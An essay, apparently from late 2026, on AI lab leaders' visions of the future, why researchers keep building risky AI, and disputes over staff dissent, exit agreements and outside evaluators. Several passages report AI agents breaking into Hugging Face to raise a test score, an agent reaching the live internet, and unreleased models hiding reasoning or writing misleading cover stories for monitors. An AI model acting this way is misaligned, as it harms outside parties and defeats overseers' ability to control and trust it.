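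Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, argues in TIME's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) that what people expect of the future determines what they feel obliged to do today. She calls any picture of where the world is heading an "eschatology", a term from theology. The democratic socialist Zohran Mamdani has one, in which people build a better future with free childcare and buses. So does Stephen Miller, who designed much of the US crackdown on immigration and wants to recover a lost past. Bucar argues that the eschatology of technology leaders is influencing how they develop AI behind closed doors.

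People's expectations about AI influence what they do but don't determine it. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to transform everything, yet they feel obliged to do opposite things about it. The difference depends on whether they expect the transformation to go well and whether they think anyone can steer it.

Opinio Juris' *Conjuring the End* (2025) finds another religious habit on both sides of the AI debate, dealing in secrets and things that nobody can know. Traditionally, people learned about the end of the world by revelation. Clark recalls walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei in the early years, feeling that they could see something coming that others had not noticed. Unlike a prophet, he was extrapolating from experiments. Other researchers could check by training larger models, which did improve.

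A few people expect machines to replace humanity and are glad. According to Truthdig, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, believes that the universe is evolving towards digital life and that people should welcome this. He thinks it will almost certainly turn out well, as long as nobody tries to stop or enslave the new minds. Hinton also takes seriously the prediction that machines will outrank people, but it frightens him.

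People who welcome a successor argue that intelligence or happiness matters more than which species has it. Moravec's and Kurzweil's readers can at least hope to survive, because they expect to upload themselves. Page's view offers no such hope. It also depends on more intelligent beings behaving well or enjoying their existence. The boat is a reason to doubt this, because it shows that an agent can become extremely good at getting points without wanting anything a person would consider worth having.

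### A technology like electricity

In the week that Jacob Coxon resigned, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told Gilman that he refuses to believe in either heaven or hell (Gilman 2026, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the best-known theory of this kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object that people who expect utopia and people who expect doom both treat AI like a separate species. They think electricity and the internet, which also transformed the world, are better comparisons. They mean this as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat AI. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

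Their prediction relies on the difference between inventing something and using it. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as a language model, from building products with it and from the spread of those products through society. A company may have an excellent model and still lack a useful product, and once the product exists, customers need time to change how they work. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar pace, governments and companies will have time to notice problems and fix them.

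*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier inventions. A virus can also spread slowly before it spreads quickly. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* suggests that Narayanan expects AI to become able to replace people in much of what they do over the next few decades, and says that if he does, "normal" is the wrong word.

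Narayanan and Kapoor reject the "fast takeoff" that Good's loop would produce, but they did not set out to refute every argument for it. They say in *AI as Normal Technology* that they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. This is fair, and it means that deciding between their view and Clark's will depend largely on what happens.

### What is left when the religion goes

Clark could make his argument without the dark bedroom and the creature, and people could accept it without wanting to live forever. He argues that developers train systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, that these systems sometimes maximise a score in ways nobody wanted, and that the systems are starting to help build their successors.

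The events of 2026 support this plain version. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to improve a test score did roughly what the boat had done, except that the break-in had a real victim. In October 2025 Clark asked where AI-assisted AI research would be in one or two years. Thirteen months later, METR tentatively credited AI with most of the speed-up at his company.

They also count against people who dismissed the whole subject as fantasy. Most contributors to the 2008 report in *IEEE Spectrum* thought a computer could in principle match the human brain, but that this was at least centuries away. AI systems still don't match people at everything, but in 2026 they produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Kurzweil's confidence in rapid progress now looks better founded than those experts' doubts. The results don't support his belief in uploading the mind, because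 we learn very little about how to copy a person from a machine that proves theorems.

Other parts of the picture of AI as an otherworldly being fit events poorly. OpenAI noticed when an agent reached the live internet in September and paused the training of its most capable models, whereas a god would arrive whether or not anyone wanted it. Heidy Khlaaf blamed the Hugging Face incident on the poor container OpenAI had built, which is the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor would lead us to expect. The historian's point that people are "still driving the story", from an essay published by the Hoover Institution, was true of both episodes.

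But the same break-in exposes a gap in the theory of normal technology. Slow adoption protects people from a product they have to buy and learn to use. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's agents, which got in through the internet. METR's finding is also a problem for the theory, because it concerns the invention of new models, which slow adoption does little to delay.

People can also explain the fear of extinction without religious language, though extinction then seems less certain. AI would have to improve itself quickly and have goals that differ from people's own, and every attempt to intervene would have to fail. Researchers can study each of these conditions separately and estimate its probability, as Paul Christiano has tried to do for the outcome as a whole. When people stop picturing AI's arrival as a single event, they can also more easily consider lesser disasters, such as an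 AI agent that causes great damage before people stop it.

The next few years should help show which picture is better. If stronger containers and outside testing make escapes rarer while the models keep improving, AI will look more like a dangerous but manageable technology, such as aviation. If the models keep finding ways out that their developers had not considered, Clark's word "creature" will seem more reasonable, even to people who think the models are not conscious.

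## If they are afraid, why do they keep building?

In off-the-record interviews, Jasmine Sun asked lab researchers why they were building the technology if they thought it might destroy millions of jobs and perhaps kill everybody, and whether doing so felt "dissonant". The most common answer was that the benefits would be worth it. Others said that somebody was going to build it anyway, that they could make it safer by taking part, and that they might as well secure a stake in the future. Sun told 80,000 Hours that in their place she probably wouldn't build it. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said labs keep building because of both commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers. He added that he does safety research at the company because he hopes it will make extinction less likely.

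### "The benefits are worth the risk"

Dario Amodei has personal reasons for wanting AI's benefits soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

The promise of cures is a good reason to build AI now only if the cures are real, if they outweigh the chance of catastrophe, and if waiting for safer methods would do more harm than good. In time, anyone will be able to check whether the cures arrive. The effect of waiting is harder to judge, but a rough calculation can compare the deaths AI might prevent with the risk of extinction. About 62 million people die each year. If we assume, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the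 day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million deaths on average. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who joined Anthropic despite putting the risk in double digits, doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify that risk. He adds that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safety research to improve. Amodei now says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, his hopes for medicine are a reason to slow down, unless the risk is already tiny. Someone who thinks researchers would achieve nothing in the extra time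 should see those hopes as a reason to keep going.

### "Somebody else will build it anyway"

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else might build it instead. Amodei makes the fullest version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, because the recipe for it is so simple. He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

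Techno-determinism is the belief that a technology will arrive whatever any person or company decides. Sun found it widespread among the researchers, and it worried her more than their optimism did. It can also be comforting. When Kaste asked the founder of an AI dating start-up why he was smiling about a p(doom) of 50%, he replied, "I'm smiling about it because there's nothing we can do about it."

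We can easily check one part of the argument by counting the months between one lab's new model and a rival's equivalent. If the gap is short, a company that stopped alone would delay the technology very little. But we can't use this gap to predict what would happen if they all stopped, because each company is moving fast partly to keep up with the rest. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He says that new technologies go where the money is, and that regulation changes where the money is.

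Amodei's change of mind is some evidence for this. In January he saw a path only to a "slight moderation", in which democracies denied chips to authoritarian states and spent part of their lead on caution. By September he was campaigning for something close to what he had called untenable, writing that "we must slow the pace". He still rejects a complete pause, and the industry may not slow down.

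In a race, the belief that rivals won't slow down is partly self-fulfilling. Suppose two labs must each decide whether to slow down, with invented scores for the results. Each gets 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Both labs do best when both slow down, but a lab should expect a higher score from slowing down only if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to do the same. If each puts the chance at 60%, both race, and each can then cite the other as proof that nobody could have slowed down.

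Better information could break this deadlock. Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside every lab so that companies can verify one another's promises. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, a lab would race even if it knew its rival would stop, and only a penalty would stop it. Carlsmith suspects some developers are like this, which is one reason he doesn't think Anthropic should simply shut down by itself.

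Elon Musk used the same argument to explain why he entered the race after years of warnings. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. If his choice makes no difference, that removes an objection to joining but doesn't give him a reason to join. Carlsmith cites wanting to be "part of the action" as an example of a bad justification.

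Yudkowsky and Soares are also suspicious of engineers who say that China will build superintelligence if they don't. They point out that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began, and that someone who dreaded superintelligence no matter who built it would at least suggest a treaty. The second criticism applies less to Amodei than it used to, since his September plan includes an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

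### "Better a careful builder than a careless one"

According to Nolan, Jacob Coxon said his colleagues at Anthropic were trying to build advanced AI first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Amodei describes the strategy differently. Under his "Race to the Top", Anthropic is supposed to get rivals to copy its practices, making the total risk lower than if the company didn't exist. He writes that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

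For that to work, Anthropic has to be more careful than its rivals, its example has to change what they do, and the improvement has to outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race. Outsiders can check whether rivals adopted a practice after Anthropic did, though not always why. Even CA23, a critic, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Carlsmith feels worse about such a world when he imagines it, but he warns that one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

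CA23 argues from Anthropic's conduct that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and would then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 estimates that lead at less than a month. If the research needs the extra year or two that Amodei mentions, that lead would provide less than a twelfth of the time, so Anthropic would still need its competitors to slow down.

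The argument also tends to produce more competitors. Musk started an AI company after warning that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI. Each may have thought he was more careful than his competitors, but they can't all be the most careful.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but doesn't really argue for it. It is also unclear what would change Amodei's mind. A reader of Carlsmith's essay quotes Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, as saying he would personally stop if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the AI only might be that dangerous, he would ask what a pause could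 achieve, and whether other companies would join in or laugh. So even a careful company might keep building under grave uncertainty because it expected the others to keep building.

### "Safety research needs the strongest models"

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to learn much from. Studying their alignment would have been like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

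Amodei says safety researchers had to wait for newer models. We can test this by repeating recent safety experiments on models that are a year or two old. If the old models misbehave in the same ways and the same remedies work, researchers didn't need the new ones. If the problems appear only in the latest models, Amodei is right.

But the argument justifies studying existing models, not building the next one. If today's models are a gold mine, researchers could study them for a long time. The case for building stronger AI is that it might do the alignment research itself. Marks says the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align current models. Carlsmith thinks this is the best hope unless developers get lucky, but he isn't reassured. People would have little experience with AIs that do this research,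 would struggle to check their work, and might not know whether some of them were sabotaging it.

The argument is also becoming a weaker reason to take a job at a lab. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so some people can now study its strongest models without helping to make them more capable.

### "My own part is too small to matter"

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an engineer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but thinks her work hardly affects the odds. She may be right that her effect is small but wrong to ignore it. If her work raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, and resigning would remove the added risk, then with 8.2 billion people alive, her resignation would prevent 8,200 deaths on average.

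The figure is invented but not absurd. If the risk is 10% and 100,000 people contribute to it equally, each person's share is one in a million. But resigning may change the risk by a very different amount, depending on what the company and everyone else do next.

| What happens after she resigns | Change in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces her | Down by 1 in a million | 8,200 fewer |
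| Her replacement is just as productive and careful | None | No change |
| Her replacement misses dangers she would have caught, and adds 1.5 in a million | Up by 0.5 in a million | 4,100 more |
| Her replacement is just like her, but her public warning helps to pass a good law | Down by 2 in a million | 16,400 fewer |

A careful engineer could therefore do harm by leaving. This is the best reason for someone like Evan Hubinger to stay, but it is a weaker one for someone who mainly makes models more powerful. People are also harder to replace than the argument often assumes. Sun mentions $100 million pay packages for researchers labs want to poach, and no company would pay that for somebody it could easily replace.

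A similar argument concerns time. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, told Kaste that Musk might reason that if superintelligence is going to kill everyone, building it first would shorten humanity's existence by perhaps "a couple of weeks", because OpenAI would have built it soon afterwards. But two weeks for 8.2 billion people add up to about 315 million years of life, or roughly four million 75-year lifetimes.

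### Getting used to the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think explanations based on individual incentives contain some truth but are overdone. They put more weight on optimism, attachment to pet ideas and the way people get used to risk. They write that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei once put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, at least 10,000 times higher, and added that this left a 75–90% chance of everything going fine.

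Their best historical comparison is with anaesthetists. In the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died from anaesthesia, and the rate stayed at about that level for more than two decades, although doctors studied it extensively. Nobody wanted patients to die, but the rate seemed low compared with that of surgery, and doctors had stopped seeing the deaths as preventable. Then the profession adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and deaths fell by a factor of about a hundred.

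Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many builders say they believe in the danger without feeling it. In 2015 Sam Altman remarked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares find no grief or horror in the remark and guess that he wasn't picturing his friends dead. Their explanation seems plausible for a quip made before OpenAI existed, but less so for Coxon, who resigned, or for Jakub Pachocki, who still remembers the night in 2023 when the prospect sank in.

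They also claim that people who understood the threat didn't start AI companies. They had spoken to many of the founders beforehand, which gives the claim some weight. But if they treat founding a company as a sign that the founder didn't understand the threat, no founder could be a counterexample.

### Cognitive dissonance

In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), the psychologist Leon Festinger argued that people find it unpleasant when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and that they try to reduce the conflict much as they try to reduce hunger. A smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous can quit or decide that the evidence is weak. He can also keep smoking, still believe it is dangerous, and justify it by thinking that he would get fat if he stopped. A frightened lab researcher can likewise resign, decide that AI is safe, or keep working and tell herself that somebody else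 would build it anyway.

In 1959 Festinger and his student James Carlsmith (not the Carlsmith who joined Anthropic) published the classic experiment. Male students at Stanford spent an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter of a turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Later, all the students rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who hadn't lied gave an average of −0.45, those who had lied for $20 gave −0.05, and those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that the students paid $20 had a good enough excuse for lying, while those paid $1 didn't and so persuaded themselves that they had told the truth.

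If Festinger is right, a very well-paid researcher at an AI lab should feel less need to convince herself that AI is harmless, because her pay already gives her an obvious reason to be there. High pay may therefore help people stay in the job while still being afraid. The theory of motivated reasoning predicts the opposite, that people with more money at stake will be more biased.

The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. In 2024 Vaidis and colleagues published results from a later version, run in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants, some of whom wrote essays in favour of a policy they opposed. Writing the essay shifted their opinions. But contrary to the theory's prediction, students who had felt free to refuse shifted no more than those who hadn't.

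Dissonance is also hard to recognise in a particular person. One reader accused Joe Carlsmith of "tying himself in knots to justify taking the job". Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the arguments differently. He could have written the same essay whether he was reasoning honestly or rationalising, so it is more useful to check his premises than to guess at his state of mind.

Voicing fear might relieve the conflict. A researcher who has signed an open letter can think of herself as someone who warned everybody, and may find it easier to keep doing the work. But speaking out can also make a conflict worse. In 1994 Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues reported an experiment in which some students recorded a speech urging teenagers to use condoms, some recalled occasions when they hadn't used them, and some did both. Of those who did both, 83% then bought condoms when given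 the chance, compared with half or fewer in each of the other groups.

Warning about AI may therefore push someone to act if something reminds her that her conduct doesn't match her words, and soothe her if nothing does. Coxon gave lab researchers such a reminder when he asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Hubinger and Marks signed the July letter, as Coxon did, but they stayed and he left, so their cases don't show which effect is more likely.

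An experiment could better show whether speaking out helps worried employees stay or pushes them out. Researchers would invite 1,000 randomly chosen lab employees to publish a short statement of their worries, and invite another 1,000 a year later. They would compare resignations during that year among everyone in each group, whether or not they accepted, because the most worried people are the most likely to accept. If 100 people in the later group left and only 70 in the earlier one, luck would be an unlikely explanation, and speaking out would seem to help people stay. If 130 in the earlier group left, it would seem to push them out.

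### The bomb designers who were not afraid

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had been an anti-nuclear activist who expected to die in a nuclear war. In 1987 he moved to Livermore, California, to study the scientists who designed nuclear weapons there. He was surprised that they did not fear the weapons they created, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* (1996). He lived among laboratory staff, went to church with them and joined their basketball team. Secrecy kept him from observing the work itself, so his book relies on interviews, according to Danny Reviews' review of it, *Nuclear Rites*.

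Gusterson thinks the staff learned their confidence partly from nuclear tests. He told Guernica that new designers served an apprenticeship until they got a test of their own, and that some people worked 80 hours a week as a test approached. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), he argues that overcoming the technical obstacles together strengthened the scientists' belief that competent people could control nuclear weapons. They extended this sense of mastery to deterrence, the policy of preventing war by threatening to retaliate. Many were sure that nobody would ever use their bombs. One told Gusterson that he could never work on conventional weapons because that would be immoral.

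The weapons designers also learned to avoid mentioning death when they talked about the bomb. They called it a "device" and said that it "carbonized" people. By the 1980s the tests took place underground, so designers saw needles flicker on their instruments and later a crater in the desert. Gusterson compared three scientists who had watched earlier explosions in the open. One found the result spectacular. Another was stunned and had misgivings about his work from then on. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and eventually stopped designing nuclear weapons.

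Some of this would be familiar in an AI lab, such as the long hours, the clever colleagues and the pleasure of solving hard problems with expensive equipment. Saying "10%" may also be a little like saying "carbonized", because the speaker can say either without picturing a body. The weapons scientists were techno-determinists too, and thought nobody could stop or reverse the development of nuclear weapons. Gusterson disagrees. South Africa destroyed its nuclear weapons, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union, and the United States stopped testing in 1992 although its weapons laboratories were unhappy about it.

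The comparison with Livermore's bomb designers fails when it comes to fear. They suppressed theirs and rarely mentioned the human effects of their bombs, whereas staff at Anthropic post on X that their technology could kill everyone, and their chief executive mostly agrees. The bomb designers could believe that their weapons would stay in storage, but AI companies want people to use their models every day. A bomb does nothing until someone decides to set it off, while AI lab staff fear systems that act without permission. Each successful nuclear test made the designers feel more in control, but the Hugging Face break-in, which also began as a test, gave OpenAI's staff good reason to feel less in control.

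The terrified scientist Gusterson describes could discuss the bomb as technically as any of his colleagues, but he left because of what he had felt. If AI staff are like him, those who watched a model escape should be more likely to resign than colleagues who put the same probability on AI catastrophe but only read about the escape afterwards.

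## What happens inside a company when staff voice fear?

Frightened employees can resign, but they can also stay and complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation that is going wrong "exit" and staying to complain "voice". Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives them more reason to complain.

Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railways stayed bad although lorries competed for the same cargo. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained the loudest. The state covered the railway's losses, so its managers hardly felt the loss of business either. When people can easily leave an organization, the pressure from complaints can therefore weaken.

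When worried researchers leave a lab, those who stay could become too few to change its decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 researchers want their company to stop training a model, and that the managers would give in if 150 of them threatened to resign together. If 80 have already left for a more careful rival, only 120 remain, and the managers can ignore them.

By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike and co-founder John Schulman went to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever started his own company. These moves may have made Anthropic more careful, but they left worried staff at OpenAI with fewer allies.

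People often leave AI companies publicly. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who were "loud quitting" in one week of February 2026. One wrote for the *New York Times* and another posted a two-page letter with footnotes. Jacob Coxon's resignation that September reached far more people than anything he could have said in a meeting. Resigning can therefore be a way to speak up, as long as people are free to speak afterwards, which many who left OpenAI were not until May 2024.

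### The exit agreements of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that they had made this promise. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

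Soon after Piper's article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. On 23 May the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

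OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's shares, but the threat of losing them could still keep former staff quiet. Because people who signed the agreement could not reveal that it existed, an outsider who heard no complaints could not tell whether a former employee was content or had signed. Timur Kuran described preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their views under social pressure. OpenAI went further by putting the pressure into a contract.

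Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) in August of a "chilling effect" on current employees who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

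- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money.
- Staff could report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

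All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", many of them by name. Staff may have become braver or more worried, but the two letters also asked for different things. The first would have given employees rights against their employers, while OpenAI's leaders supported the second. We therefore can't infer much from the number of signatures about how freely staff can disagree with their managers.

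### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI had fired researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety-planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

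A more public dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had brought in to study the break-in.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. On 9 October the company wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement to Forlini for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026),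 the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but gave no details. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, he needed close contact with outsiders to build trust, and he made every effort to follow the rules as they stood at the time.

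Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and the executive's messages stayed mixed with her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

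Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow their reasoning and notice misbehaviour. He says he told his managers what he was doing, coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The three also deny leaking the news that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor.

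Korbak's and OpenAI's accounts of his contact with METR conflict less than they seem to. Korbak says only that OpenAI objected to how he talked to METR, not that it objected to his talking to them. An employee whose job is to brief an outside investigator can still tell that investigator something he shouldn't. The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation. If OpenAI published the policies with their dates, outsiders could judge much of this without seeing confidential material.

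Employers often have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal, including privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. OpenAI also has strong reasons to guard information about models that can break into other companies' computers. But its silence leaves colleagues guessing which conduct was the problem. Even someone who fully believes OpenAI may decide it is safer not to answer an evaluator's question, because they don't know what is allowed. The chilling effect the three describe could therefore be real even if the company had good grounds for firing all of them.

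The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. But on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff would examine its models and safeguards. This counts against any theory that OpenAI simply wanted to stop working with METR.

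The fear about access was better founded. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

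Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

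OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. Nothing public shows whether the dismissals influenced the programme's terms.

### The argument over unreleased models

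In late November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic took a different disagreement to the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models, which were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some of these models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

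The staff were debating whether to release future frontier models, keep them for use inside the companies, or stop training new ones.

Keeping a model internal would prevent customers from misusing it, and the company could still sell what the model produced, such as scientific results. But it would do much less to prevent a loss of control, because unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company could also still use its best model to build the next one. And only a few companies would have the strongest AI, the concentration of power that Jakub Pachocki fears. Stopping training would address all of these dangers better but hurt the business much more. Some of the people Mills spoke to think researchers will find a technical solution, which would make a permanent halt unnecessary.

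Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This is a little surprising, because Dario Amodei had been warning publicly for months, Altman had just praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic had said that concern rises with seniority. The complaint may come from a different part of the company, or staff may think that executives understand the danger in principle but do not know what the latest tests show.

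Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied that the debate was taking place. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had recently delayed training, which allowed more security work, and that it might slow down or hold back again even if doing so hurt the company.

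The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how senior they are or what they have seen. They also chose to speak, and employees who are satisfied with the safety of the models have little reason to risk their jobs by talking to a reporter. Based on LinkedIn headcounts from July, two dozen people would be roughly one in 600 of the two companies' staff, and some of the sources work elsewhere. Their agreement is good evidence that a serious argument was going on, but the claim that "many" employees share their view is an estimate by people on one side of that argument.

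### How much can staff change?

In *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay from early 2025, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade argues that the people who build AI have more power over it than their chief executives do, because so few people can do the work. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had grown since. Outstanding researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. A lab cannot quickly replace such people, so it has to listen to them.

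He adds that staff hear more outside criticism than executives do, and have less pride invested in past decisions and less reason to maximise the share price. He accepts that leaders control the budgets for training models, that probably no single employee can stop a release, and that others will replace those who resign. He wants researchers to organise, and suggests they could elect a member of the company's board or form a works council, a body of employees that some countries require companies to consult. In Hirschman's terms, these steps would strengthen voice without anyone having to leave.

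His best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. This shows that staff have great power when nearly all of them threaten to leave together and have somewhere to go, but that power does not automatically make a company more cautious. OpenAI's staff used it to restore the chief executive, and they also had a financial reason to do so, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Three board members who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence lost their seats at that time, according to Fortune.

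Google employees won a more cautious policy in 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

OpenAI reversed its policy on exit agreements after one man refused to sign and a journalist published the documents. Public embarrassment probably mattered more than the scarcity of researchers, since the people affected had already left. The company also lost little, because it gave up a power it said it had never used and its products were not affected.

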